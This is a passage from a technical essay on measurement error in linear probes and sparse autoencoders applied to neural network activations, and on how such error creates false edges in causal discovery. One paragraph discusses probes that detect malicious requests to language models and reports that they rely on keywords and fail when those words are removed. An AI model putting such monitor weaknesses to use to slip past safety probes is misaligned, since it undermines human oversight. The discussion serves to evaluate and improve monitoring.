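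Calibrating the readout by dividing it by $R^2$ makes the error uncorrelated with the truth instead of with the readout, so it resembles classical error. The slope is then right when the readout is the outcome, but too small by a factor of $R^2$ when it is the predictor. An analyst can choose the scale that suits one role, but a variable in a causal graph may have both roles, as an effect of one variable and a cause of another.

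### Two probes on one activation

The problem gets worse when both variables are readouts from the same activation. Suppose dissatisfaction and lateness each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. Suppose also that the activation contains only two numbers, dissatisfaction and lateness, each with independent noise of variance 1 added. The encoding directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are orthogonal.

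The obvious probes each read a single number. Each number has variance 2, half of it from the feature, so its reliability is 0.5. The features correlate at 0.5, but the readouts correlate at only 0.25, in line with Spearman's formula.

For least-squares probes, solving the equations gives weights of (0.467, 0.133) for dissatisfaction and (0.133, 0.467) for lateness. The dissatisfaction probe puts weight on the second number because lateness is correlated with dissatisfaction and the first number alone is noisy. Each readout has variance 0.533 and their covariance is 0.367, so they correlate at 0.367/0.533, or 0.69. This is more than a third higher than the true correlation, which the other pair of probes halved on the same activations.

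In the equation for $r$, the features' real correlation contributes about 0.118 of the 0.367. Cross-loading adds 0.124 and shared error another 0.124, so two thirds of the covariance is an artefact of the probes. Spearman's correction, which divides by the reliabilities, would move the estimate further from the truth. The weight vectors have a cosine of 0.53, so a researcher who took them for the network's own directions for the two concepts would wrongly conclude that those directions overlap.

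Checking the probes' accuracy wouldn't reveal any of this. The second number raises $R^2$ only from 0.50 to 0.53.

These least-squares probes would also inflate the correlation on reviews in which lateness and dissatisfaction were independent, where the readouts would still correlate at 0.53. If the researcher had instead fitted the probes on such reviews, each would have put all its weight on its own number, and the readouts would have correlated at 0.25 on the original reviews. In this example, the correlation between the concepts in the training texts determines whether the probes dilute or exaggerate the correlation they are used to measure.

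The least-squares pair is better, though, for a regression that predicts an outside outcome. Suppose returns depend on dissatisfaction alone, with a slope of 1. Regressing returns on both least-squares readouts gives the correct slopes of 1 and 0, while regressing them on the two raw numbers gives 0.47 and 0.13. Fitting the probes already serves as regression calibration, since each prediction uses everything the activation contains about both concepts.

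This advantage disappears when the activation also encodes the outcome. The true slope of lateness on dissatisfaction is 0.5, but regressing the lateness readout on the dissatisfaction readout gives 0.69. Replacing the lateness readout with perfect human labels gives the same result. The dissatisfaction readout already contains some evidence about lateness, and Boe and colleagues' condition rules out this extra information.

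Probes on image classifiers can rely on evidence that is only correlated with the object they are meant to detect. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted logistic probes for 148 kinds of object to activations of ResNet50, an image-recognition network. For each object they then collected the probe's false positives, such as horseless pictures that the horse probe had marked as horses, and fitted a second probe to tell these from other horseless pictures. The second probe was therefore trained without any pictures of horses. When tested on real examples, the second probes averaged 74 per cent accuracy, against 81 per cent for the standard ones, and the two kinds of weight vector had an average cosine of 0.62. Most of a standard probe's accuracy could evidently be reached without training on the object, although some of the false positives may have resembled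 the object itself rather than its usual surroundings.

### Decoding weights and encoding patterns

Neuroscientists ran into the same problem when they fitted classifiers to brain recordings and interpreted the weights as a map of the brain. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a *filter*, the weights that extract a signal from the data, from a *pattern*, the way the signal appears in the data. In the notation above, the columns of $W$ are filters and the columns of $D$ are the true patterns.

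Their simplest example has two sensors. One records the signal plus a heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the best filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0) because the second sensor doesn't record the signal. Its large weight in the filter only cancels the heartbeat. In another example, two classes differ only in the first channel, but noise in the two channels is correlated. The best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, which raises the correlation between readout and class from 0.83 to 0.92.

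For a single readout, Haufe and colleagues convert the filter $w$ to a pattern with

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_h w}{\mathrm{Var}(r)},$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance matrix of the data. For a least-squares probe this is proportional to the covariance of each number with the label, and for a label with two classes that is the difference between the two class means. They tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, in which a distractor was much stronger than the signal. The weights of a plain logistic classifier correlated with the true pattern at only 0.44, while the converted patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99.

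But the conversion can't separate concepts that occur together, as Haufe and colleagues acknowledge. In the two-number example, the dissatisfaction probe converts to a pattern proportional to (1, 0.5), although the encoding direction is (1, 0). Dissatisfied reviews have higher values of the second number because more of them concern late deliveries. Regressing the activation on both labels together would recover (1, 0) and (0, 1) exactly. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) calls a model that predicts activations from properties an *encoding probe*, and the usual kind of probe a *decoding probe*. This regression works only if the researcher has labels for every correlated concept that matters.

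Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) contain both kinds of vector. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) explains that the encoder works as a filter and the decoder as a pattern, and that the two agree only if the dictionary's directions are orthogonal. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) reports some confusion over which set contains the "true" feature vectors, and proves that a feature can have a distinct vector of each kind. An SAE's readouts come from the encoder, so naming a feature after its decoder direction doesn't show that its readout is free of cross-loading.

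### Difference-of-means, ridge and logistic probes

Instead of solving the least-squares equations, many researchers use the *difference of means*, the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. Fel and colleagues recommend it as the direction along which the network writes the concept. Their derivation assumes that the concept varies independently of everything else in the data used to estimate the direction, as in a balanced set of contrasting examples. In the two-number example, such a set gives the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the readouts along them correlate at 0.25 on the original reviews.

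On the original reviews, the difference of means for dissatisfaction points along (1, 0.5), like the converted pattern. Projecting the activation onto that direction and onto its counterpart for lateness gives two readouts with a correlation of 0.88. This is worse than least squares, which balances the extra evidence against the noise that comes with it. The table shows how the correlation between the readouts changes with the noise. The true correlation is 0.50, and the researcher fits the last two kinds of probe on the correlated reviews.

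| Noise variance | One number each | Least squares | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Least squares is correct when there is no noise and gets worse as the noise grows. At a noise variance of 0.25, the probes explain 81 per cent of the variance in the labels, which most people would call good, but they still give 0.59 where the correct value is 0.50. The difference of means is wrong even without noise, because its cross-loading comes from the texts.

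*Ridge* probes lie between least-squares and difference-of-means probes. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which stops a probe with thousands of weights from fitting chance patterns in the sample. With no penalty, it is least squares. As the penalty grows, the probe's direction approaches that of the covariance with the label, which is the same as that of the difference of means. With noise variance 1 and a penalty equal to the variance of each number, the correlation is 0.80. The size of the effect in a real network has to be measured by experiment.

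A logistic probe points in the same direction as a least-squares probe if the activations in the two classes are Gaussian with equal covariance, the sample is large and there is no penalty. A penalty also pulls its direction towards the difference of means. In Haufe and colleagues' simulation, adding a squared penalty to the logistic classifier raised the correlation of its weights with the true pattern from 0.44 to 0.76. If the sample is small, a hyperplane may separate the training examples perfectly, as one did for all 148 objects in Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' study. The weights of an unpenalised probe then grow without limit, and their direction can depend on the optimiser.

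The error also depends on which number the researcher takes from a logistic probe. If the probability is well calibrated, its error averages zero at every predicted value, so it behaves like a Berkson measurement. The weighted sum before the logistic function is on a different scale, so slopes on it are not comparable with slopes on the label. Cutting the probability at 0.5 produces a yes-or-no variable with some misclassification, and the resulting bias depends on how common the concept is.

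In real language models, these probes differ far more than in the two-number example. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) probed Llama-3.1-8B for whether it would follow the developer's instruction or a conflicting one from the user. They compared the difference of means, the least-squares direction (the same difference multiplied by the inverse of the within-class covariance), and penalised logistic regression. The probes' best accuracies were 0.81, 0.97 and 0.92, respectively. Averaged over layers, the difference of means was almost orthogonal to the other two directions, with an absolute cosine of 0.02 with least squares and 0.07 with logistic regression. Those two had a cosine of only 0.30 with each other, although in theory they should agree. The logistic penalty and the use of 5,000 points to fit thousands of weights could explain the discrepancy.

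*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) compares the weights and patterns of 150 penalised logistic probes on two models. The probes predicted whether an activation from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when inserted into a run without such reasoning. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other, compared with 0.98 in the two-number example. The patterns were almost identical to the differences of means, with a median cosine of 0.99. Leaving out a fifth of the questions barely changed the patterns, but the least similar versions of the same probe's weights had a median cosine of about 0.83.

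Such low cosines mean that much of a real probe's weight goes to cancelling other variation in the activation, which can be an advantage. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) points out that if a second feature's encoding direction isn't orthogonal to the first's, the best separating direction for the first feature differs from its encoding direction, even when the features are unrelated. Suppose two independent features have encoding directions with a cosine of 0.5, again with noise of variance 1. Readings taken along the encoding directions have a correlation of 0.67, even though the features are uncorrelated. Least-squares probes partly cancel the overlap and reduce the correlation to 0.29.

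Probes with little cross-loading and little shared error, such as those that read one number each in the example, therefore make the relation between features look weaker than it is. Least-squares probes fitted to texts in which the concepts occur together can make it look stronger than it is, and differences of means from the same texts can exaggerate it even more. So a correlation of 0.3 between two readouts is not a lower bound on the correlation between the features, and it doesn't even show that the features are correlated.

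## Experiments on what probes read when concepts are correlated

In the two-number example, a probe's cross-loading depended on how strongly the concepts were correlated in the texts used to fit it. Testing this on a real network requires data in which the experimenter controls the correlation and knows the true label of every concept. Ordinary text seldom meets either condition, so most researchers who have run such tests generated or altered their own data, which gives them exact labels but covers a narrow range of material.

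### Sentences with a controlled correlation

The dragon sentence is one of 382,459 training sentences that Mueller and colleagues generated from a grammar. The possible subject areas were news, science, fantasy and other. They then correlated two values, usually science and positive sentiment, by oversampling sentences that had both. They fitted logistic probes to the middle layers of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and tested them on 1,007 sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated. They scored each probe by the correlation between its readout and the label on the test sentences. A positive-sentiment probe that partly detects science scores lower on this test because science is no longer correlated with positive sentiment.

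The probes' scores stayed steady up to a training correlation of about 0.5 and got worse beyond it. When the researchers paired the past tense with the passive voice instead, the scores dropped sharply once the correlation reached 0.9. The researchers conclude that, with a well-chosen method, correlated concepts may not be a problem unless the correlation is nearly complete.

That conclusion is too optimistic for studying relations between readouts. The table below shows results from the same test on the two-number example, with least-squares probes and noise of variance 1. The last column is the correlation between the two readouts on test data, which should be zero because the features are independent in that data.

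| Training correlation | Cross-loading as a share of the gain | Test score | Correlation between the readouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

As in the experiment, the test score stays steady up to a training correlation of 0.5 and then falls. But at 0.5, the readouts of two independent features already correlate at 0.53. A small cross-loading lowers the score only in proportion to its square, but raises the correlation between the readouts in direct proportion. The real probes were probably less noisy than these, since they classified their own concepts almost perfectly. With a noise variance of 0.1, the readouts of independent features would correlate at 0.12 after training at a correlation of 0.5, and at 0.57 after training at 0.9.

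Mueller and colleagues also checked that each probe was no better than chance at classifying the other concepts. This doesn't rule out cross-loading either. Suppose tense and sentiment are independent and balanced, with past tense and positive sentiment coded as 1 and their opposites as −1, and each readout equals its own concept plus 0.3 times the other. Thresholding the tense readout at zero then classifies every sentence's tense correctly and matches its sentiment half the time. The two readouts still correlate at 0.6/1.09, or 0.55, even though the concepts are independent.

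So the experiment is good evidence that a moderate correlation in the training texts doesn't stop a probe from detecting its own concept, but it doesn't establish how large the cross-loadings were. The researchers could find out from their existing data by correlating the probes' readouts with each other on the uncorrelated test sentences.

### Concepts that the network does not encode

If a network doesn't encode a concept, the gain is zero, and anything a probe detects must come from other features. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, created this case with a simulator that draws small images from a known causal graph. Of the 100 concepts they defined, only 15 affected the image. Another 60 had no effect on the image but each correlated with one of those 15 at 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, and 22 were independent of everything. The last three affected only the outcome the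 networks had to predict. The researchers trained 90 image classifiers, then fitted linear probes to their last three layers using 500 images and 30 of the concepts at a time.

They used each probe's accuracy as the measure of its concept's importance, as auditors of neural networks often do, and rescaled the scores to add up to one. The importance of the irrelevant concepts was 8 to 12 times higher at a correlation of 0.6 than at zero. This multiple is imprecise because a probe for a concept unrelated to the image should score about zero, so the multiple depends on how far above zero the baseline happened to be. Theory gives a clearer idea of the effect's size. If the network encodes the real cause perfectly, a least-squares probe for a concept that has no effect on the image but correlates with the cause at 0.6 explains 36 per cent of the label's variance.

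The probe is a valid predictor here, because the concept can be predicted from the image. But it is a mistake to treat the readout as a measurement of something the network represents separately. A readout for the real cause and a readout for a concept that is merely correlated with it would be nearly the same variable.

Rane and colleagues repeated the test on photographs of skin lesions. They trained a classifier on 19,622 photographs, none of which showed the rim of a microscope lens. They then pasted the rim into test photographs, mostly of melanomas, so that its correlation with melanoma rose in steps from 0.30 to 0.94. Although the classifier did not change, the linear probe's score for the rim in the classifier's last two layers rose to as much as 12 per cent of the total for all concepts and diagnoses. The researchers take the correct score to be zero, since the classifier could not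 have learned to rely on something absent from its training photographs. That is reasonable but not certain, because an unfamiliar object can still change a network's activations, and their own analysis found the rim in the classifier's early layers.

### What ICON assumes about shared variance

Rane and colleagues' method, ICON, gave the lens less than 1 per cent in the same test, and in the simulation its scores for irrelevant concepts barely changed with the correlation. Unlike a probe, ICON explains the activations from the labels, using those of all the concepts and the outcome together. It first finds the weighted sum of the labels and the weighted sum of the activations that have the largest covariance, subtracts what they explain and repeats. Within each pair of sums, it then ranks the concepts by the size of their weights and enters them into a regression one at a time, crediting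 each concept only with the variance it explains beyond the concepts before it.

ICON therefore assigns all the variance that two concepts explain jointly to the higher-ranked one. Rane and colleagues present this as a convention, since no calculation can divide shared variance uniquely, and they chose it to reduce false alarms. It works if the activation depends on only one of the concepts. If the activation depends on both, the convention exaggerates the difference between their contributions. Suppose a single activation value equals 0.6 times dissatisfaction plus 0.5 times lateness, and the two concepts each have variance 1 and correlate at 0.5. Their separate contributions to the variance are 0.36 and 0.25, a ratio of 59 to 41. Dissatisfaction ranks first and is assigned all the shared variance, so ICON divides the total 79 to 21.

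The ranking also assumes that the labels are equally reliable. Suppose the activation number represents only dissatisfaction. A noisy label for dissatisfaction with reliability $\lambda$ correlates with the number at $\sqrt{\lambda}$, while an exact label for lateness correlates with it at $\rho$, the correlation between the two concepts. Lateness therefore wrongly ranks first whenever $\rho^2$ is greater than $\lambda$. At a correlation of 0.6, this happens only if the dissatisfaction label's reliability is below 0.36, but at a correlation of 0.9, a reliability of 0.8 is already too low. Neither the simulation nor the lens test could reveal this problem, because the experimenters had created the concepts and knew every label exactly.

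The labels were less certain on real brain scans. Rane and colleagues audited a network that estimates a person's age from a scan. Apart from age itself, employment status had the highest linear probe score, 0.36, but ICON scored it 0.000. A conditional independence test supported ICON's score, finding no reliable relation between employment status and the network's estimate once age and the other top concepts were held fixed. The probe had presumably picked up age, since older people are more likely to have retired.

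A second network classified people as binge drinkers or not with 60.0 per cent accuracy. ICON attributed its output mainly to sex, and a network retrained on data balanced for sex reached 53.3 per cent, where chance is 50. The drop is consistent with ICON's attribution, though the smaller training set may have caused some of it. But age and sex are among the most accurately recorded facts about people, so the ranking rule should do well in these cases. A network that relied on something people report less accurately, such as how much they drink, would be a harder test.

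### Probes that detect vocabulary

Language has many such correlated features, because certain words tend to appear with certain concepts. *The Illusion of Intent* (2026) tests probes that detect malicious requests to language models. It reports their AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random malicious prompt above a random benign one. The AUROC was 1.0 on several models, but it fell below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words from the prompts.

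The researchers interpret this as a collapse, which shows that the probes relied on keywords rather than on intent. The evidence that they relied on keywords is convincing, and it means a large cross-loading on vocabulary. But a probe with no information has an AUROC of 0.5. A probe with an AUROC below 0.10 ranks the benign prompt above the malicious one in more than 90% of pairs, so reversing its sign would make it a good detector. The activations evidently still differed between the two groups. Perhaps removing the words changed the malicious prompts more than the benign ones, and the probe responded to the change. The paper's other test is cleaner because its malicious and benign prompts share the same vocabulary. Standard probes also showed weaknesses on that test, and in a small pilot, training on such pairs made them substantially more robust.

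These experiments all concern cross-loading, and none measures shared error directly. The closest evidence comes from Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, who report a cosine of 0.44 between the weight vectors of their image probes for sinks and toilets. If the remaining variation in the activations were equally strong in every direction, the errors of the two readouts would also correlate at 0.44. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the true correlation could be well above or below this. Cross-loading may also account for part of the overlap, since sinks and toilets tend to appear in the same pictures.

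### Accurate probes whose directions do nothing

Cross-loading and shared error are properties of a probe's readout. Researchers also use a probe's weights as a direction in the network, for instance to push an activation towards a later birth year and see whether the output changes. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show in *Pretty Linear Liars* that the probe with the best fit can be the worst choice for such interventions.

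Their explanation starts from the principal directions of the activations, which are perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. Because of this, a probe's weight on each direction can be worked out separately. Let $z_j$ be the position of the $j$th activation along one direction and $f_j$ its label, both centred on zero. A ridge probe chooses the weight $w$ that minimises

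$$\sum_j (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is now the size of the penalty, not a reliability. Setting the derivative to zero gives $w\left(\sum_j z_j^2 + \lambda\right) = \sum_j z_j f_j$. Dividing by the number of activations $n$ then gives

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(z, f)}{\mathrm{Var}(z) + \lambda/n}.$$

The formula shows how a direction with almost no variance can get a large weight in a least-squares probe, where $\lambda$ is zero. Even if the direction is unrelated to the label, their covariance in a sample of $n$ examples will typically be about $\sigma_z\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$ in magnitude, where $\sigma_z$ is the standard deviation along the direction and $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the label. Dividing by $\sigma_z^2$ gives a weight of about $\sigma_f/(\sigma_z\sqrt{n})$, which grows without limit as $\sigma_z$ shrinks.

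For example, suppose a probe is fit to 8,000 activations and a label with variance 1. The network uses a direction with variance 4 whose covariance with the label is 0.5, so least squares gives it a weight of 0.5/4 = 0.125. An irrelevant direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets a weight of about 1.1 by chance, nine times as much. A penalty of 10,000 adds 10,000/8,000 = 1.25 to the variance in each weight's denominator. The weight on the useful direction then falls only to 0.095, while the weight on the irrelevant one falls to about 0.0001.

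The researchers tested the argument on two networks. The first was a tiny transformer trained to predict the output of a random process with three hidden states. To predict well, it has to track the probability of each state, and the probes read those probabilities. The second was Llama-2-7B, given 8,000 prompts about named people that ended with "was born in 19". The probes read the birth year at layer 8. To test a direction in Llama, the researchers replaced one person's position along it with another person's and checked whether the predicted decade changed to the second person's. For comparison, they trained a direction to succeed at this intervention, using distributed alignment search. The table shows mean squared errors.

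| Network | Direction | Error in reading the variable | Error after intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny transformer | Least squares | 0.0001 | 0.21 |
| | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| | Trained on interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| | Trained on interventions | 0.69 | 6.4 |

In both networks, the least-squares probe read the variable best, but intervening along its direction had almost no effect. In Llama, the error after this intervention was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge direction in Llama was within 26 degrees of the trained direction, while the least-squares direction was 85 degrees away.

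In Llama, much of the least-squares probe's apparent accuracy was overfitting. A probe with 4,096 weights can explain about half the variance of 8,000 random labels by chance. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the people, the least-squares probe's error was 0.05 on the people it was fitted to and 0.38 on those held out. The ridge probe's errors were 0.27 and 0.28. An ordinary check on held-out data would have caught the overfitting.

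It would not have in the tiny transformer, where the researchers used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so the covariances contained no sampling error. The least-squares probe still did better when they held some sequences out. But 91.5 per cent of the probe's squared weight was on a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. Such a small variance may be mostly rounding error in the stored activations, in which case this half of the experiment is better evidence of the need for numerical care than of how networks encode information.

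The least-squares readout in the tiny transformer measures the hidden-state probabilities very well. However, its weights are a filter for extracting those probabilities from the activations rather than a pattern showing how the activations vary with them, so a failed intervention along the weights is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the concept.

A penalty helps only up to a point. In Llama, raising it further made the interventions less accurate. A possible reason is that a very large penalty makes each weight in the formula proportional to the covariance alone, and directions with a huge variance get large covariances by chance. Llama's top principal direction has a variance of 25,570, so with 8,000 prompts its chance covariance with an unrelated label of variance 1 would be about 1.8, over three times the useful direction's covariance in the example. Emneby and colleagues tried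 about a dozen penalties and kept the one that worked best in interventions. Most researchers instead pick the penalty by accuracy on held-out data, which may not select the same value.

Even the best directions only halved the error in Llama, and this result comes from one model and one numeric variable. The theory covers probes for continuous labels, but most probes are logistic.

### Splitting and absorption in sparse autoencoders

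An SAE has no labels to fit, so it can't learn from them that science is a sign of positive sentiment, as a probe can. Mueller and colleagues compared several kinds of SAE with their probes and found that most SAE features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, which is called *feature splitting*. A probe's accuracy generally levelled off only when it used about 10 features, and with one common design even 50 were not enough. An analyst who picks the single best feature as the readout for a concept therefore gets a measurement that misses many cases. The best single features matched the labels less well than the supervised probes did at training correlations up to 0.9.

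The same researchers then tested whether they could change one concept at a time. They took the feature that correlated best with a concept, set it to five times its highest normal value, and used probes on the last layer to measure how every concept changed. They then calculated *selectivity*, the effect on the intended value divided by the sum of the effects on all values of the other concepts. It averaged between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the SAE and the model. If the target is positive sentiment, the other concepts have eight values in total, so a selectivity of 0.3 means that the average side effect was about 42 per cent as large as the intended effect. A few features had selectivities above 1.

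Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects ($R^2$ of at least 0.98 in every case), so the side effects don't come from interactions between the features. They look more like fixed cross-loadings, but the experiment doesn't show where these arise. The feature's direction may itself contain several concepts, the later layers may derive one concept from another, or the last-layer probes may have cross-loadings of their own. Steering to five times the highest normal value also takes the network far outside what it usually encounters. The experiment covered only four concepts, simple generated sentences and two small models, so it doesn't show how common such side effects are in larger models on ordinary text.

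Splitting can be harmless if the pieces are easy to recognise. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE with one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". They also found a more troublesome kind of splitting in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One feature appears to be a fairly good detector of words that start with "s", but it doesn't activate on "short", even though the model can spell that word and a linear probe classifies it correctly. A second feature, specific to "short", activates instead. When the researchers removed the component along the probe's direction from this second feature, it no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling. The "short" feature therefore carried the information that the word starts with "s" in place of the first feature, which the researchers call *feature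 absorption*.

The cause is the penalty that makes SAEs sparse. Suppose "starts with s" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for "short" is their sum. An SAE can rebuild it with two features, each with a coefficient of 1, for a total penalty of 2. Or it can learn a single feature halfway between the two directions, which rebuilds the activation exactly with one coefficient of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. The second solution has the lower penalty, provided that the general "starts with s" feature doesn't activate when the word is "short".

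To confirm this, Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with another, as "short" does with "starts with s", the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. They then looked for absorption in hundreds of SAEs for real language models and found it in every one, more often in those that were larger or sparser. Their count is probably too low, since it includes only cases where the main feature does not activate at all and a single other feature clearly takes its place. They tested only first letters, which are easy to label but not typical of the concepts people care about. The artificial example suggests that absorption should also occur with any general concept and its special cases, such as "noun" and "dog".

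One of the paper's authors has described absorption as measurement error in the SAE. If so, the error in one readout depends on the value of another concept, which makes it a non-linear cross-loading rather than classical or Berkson error. Such an error can reverse the sign of a relation. In the artificial data, the general feature occurred in 25 per cent of activations and the specific one in 5 per cent, always together with the general one, which gives a correlation of 0.40. After absorption, the SAE's general readout responds in only 20 per cent of activations, and never when the specific one does. The correlation between the readouts is −0.11, so a concept and its special case appear to exclude each other.

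## How measurement error puts wrong edges into a causal graph

When an algorithm such as PC can condition only on a probe's readout of a feature, the feature itself still varies, so two variables that would be independent given the feature usually stay dependent. The algorithm then typically leaves an extra edge between them, though measurement error can also delete a true edge or reverse an arrow.

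### Conditioning on a noisy copy

Suppose three features, such as lateness, dissatisfaction and refund requests, form a causal chain, $z_1 \to z_2 \to z_3$. If each has variance 1 and neighbouring features have a correlation of 0.8, then $z_1$ and $z_3$ have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Their partial correlation given $z_2$ is zero, so the PC algorithm would correctly delete the edge between them.

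Now suppose the analyst observes $x_2 = z_2 + u$ instead of $z_2$, with classical error and a reliability of 0.7. In the causal graph, $x_2$ is a child of $z_2$ and isn't on the path from $z_1$ to $z_3$. Adjusting for $x_2$ therefore reduces the variation in $z_2$ but doesn't eliminate it. *Combining directed acyclic graphs and the change-in-estimate procedure as a novel approach*, a paper on choosing control variables in epidemiology, says that such an adjustment "only partially blocks" the path.

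Conditioning on $x_2$ leaves 30 per cent of the variance of $z_2$ unexplained. This remaining variance gives $z_1$ and $z_3$ a conditional covariance of 0.64 × 0.3 = 0.192, and each of them has a conditional variance of 1 − 0.64 × 0.7 = 0.552. Their partial correlation is therefore 0.192/0.552, or about 0.35, whereas conditioning on $z_2$ itself would give zero.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error*, derive the general formula for this case. If neighbours have a true correlation of $\rho$ and the error's standard deviation is $\gamma$ times that of $z_2$, then

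$$\rho_{13\cdot 2} = \frac{\gamma^2\rho^2}{1+\gamma^2-\rho^2}.$$

With no error this is zero. As the error grows, it approaches $\rho^2$, the plain correlation between the two ends, because holding fixed a measurement that is mostly noise barely changes that correlation.

If all three variables have a reliability of 0.7, neighbouring variables correlate at 0.56 and the two end variables at 0.448. The partial correlation between the end variables is then (0.448 − 0.56²)/(1 − 0.56²), or 0.20. This is smaller than the 0.35 found when only the middle variable is noisy, but only because noise in the end variables weakens every correlation that involves them.

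### Least-squares probes give a negative edge

Suppose the activation contains those same three noisy numbers, one for each feature, and a researcher fits least-squares probes to them. Each probe uses all three numbers, so it is more accurate than a single number. The $R^2$ is 0.80 for $z_2$ and 0.77 for $z_1$ and $z_3$, compared with 0.70 for the single numbers. The probes still produce a false edge, but this one is negative.

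The reason lies in the inverse of the covariance matrix. Let $\Sigma$ be the features' covariance matrix and $K = \Sigma^{-1}$. The partial correlation of two variables given all the others is

$$-\frac{K_{ij}}{\sqrt{K_{ii}K_{jj}}},$$

so a missing edge in the chain appears as a zero in $K$. If each number has error variance $s$, the least-squares readouts are $r = \Sigma(\Sigma + sI)^{-1}x$, and their covariance matrix is $\Sigma(\Sigma + sI)^{-1}\Sigma$. Inverting this gives

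$$\Sigma^{-1}(\Sigma + sI)\Sigma^{-1} = K + sK^2.$$

The extra term makes the zero entry for $z_1$ and $z_3$ nonzero, because the corresponding entry of $K^2$ is $K_{12}K_{23}$. Both $K_{12}$ and $K_{23}$ are −2.22, and a reliability of 0.7 gives $s$ = 0.43, so the entry that should be zero becomes 0.43 × 4.94 = 2.12. The diagonal entries for $z_1$ and $z_3$ become 8.20, so their partial correlation is −2.12/8.20 = −0.26.

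The minus sign arises because the middle probe adds up evidence from all three numbers. Among texts with the same middle readout, those with a high first number therefore tend to have a low third one. When the noise is small, the inverse covariance of the raw numbers is roughly $K - sK^2$, and the raw numbers and the probe readouts produce false edges of about the same strength but opposite signs.

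| What the analyst uses | Correlation of neighbours | Correlation of the ends | Partial correlation of the ends | Fisher's Z, 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True features | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy $z_2$, exact ends | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 11.5 |
| Three noisy numbers | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 6.3 |
| Three least-squares probes | 0.91 | 0.79 | −0.26 | −8.3 |

The last column is the distance from zero in standard errors, and the analyst keeps the edge if it exceeds 1.96. These distances grow with the square root of the sample size, so more data makes the analyst more certain of an edge that doesn't exist. With 10,000 texts, the 0.35 would lie 36 standard errors from zero.

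Better measurement helps, but larger samples require higher reliability. If only $z_2$ contains error, its reliability has to be above about 0.96 for the false edge to fall below the threshold in a typical sample of 1,000 texts. With 100,000 texts, which take little compute to run through a language model, it has to be above 0.996.

### Extra edges and wrong arrows in constraint-based methods

PC and related algorithms are called *constraint-based* because they build the graph from independence tests. Dai, Spirtes and Zhang (2022), in *Independence Testing-Based Approach to Causal Discovery under Measurement Error*, consider the case where every variable is measured with its own independent error. They prove that two measured variables are independent given other measured variables only if the true variables are independent without any conditioning. In a chain, every pair of variables is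 dependent, so PC keeps an edge between every pair. For a chain of five variables, it returns all ten possible edges, six of them false. It returns the same ten edges when every variable affects every later one.

On the chain of five, least-squares probes leave three false edges instead of six if the analyst conditions on all the other readouts. This is because the matrix $K^2$ has nonzero entries only for neighbours and for pairs that share a neighbour.

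The fully connected graph also has no arrows, because PC infers directions from colliders and identifies a collider by a missing edge between its two outer variables. A true collider, $z_1 \to z_2 \leftarrow z_3$, survives independent errors because they leave the outer variables independent. But least-squares probes can destroy this pattern. Suppose $z_1$ and $z_3$ each correlate at 0.6 with $z_2$, and the researcher fits the probes to numbers with a reliability of 0.7. The readouts of $z_1$ and $z_3$ then correlate at about 0.05, even though the variables themselves are independent, which is enough to keep a false edge in a typical sample of 1,700 texts or more.

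With small samples, a noisy test can also miss real dependence. Dai and colleagues give an example in which factory emissions affect air quality, which affects lung health. If the measurements are very noisy, emissions and lung disease can look independent. Air quality then looks like a collider, and an analyst may conclude that lung disease causes air pollution. The same thing happens in the chain when all three reliabilities are 0.3 and the sample has 100 texts. The test statistic for the ends is then typically about 1.9, just below the threshold for keeping an edge, while the statistics for neighbours are just above it. PC deletes the edge between the ends without conditioning on $z_2$, so its collider rule points both arrows at $z_2$.

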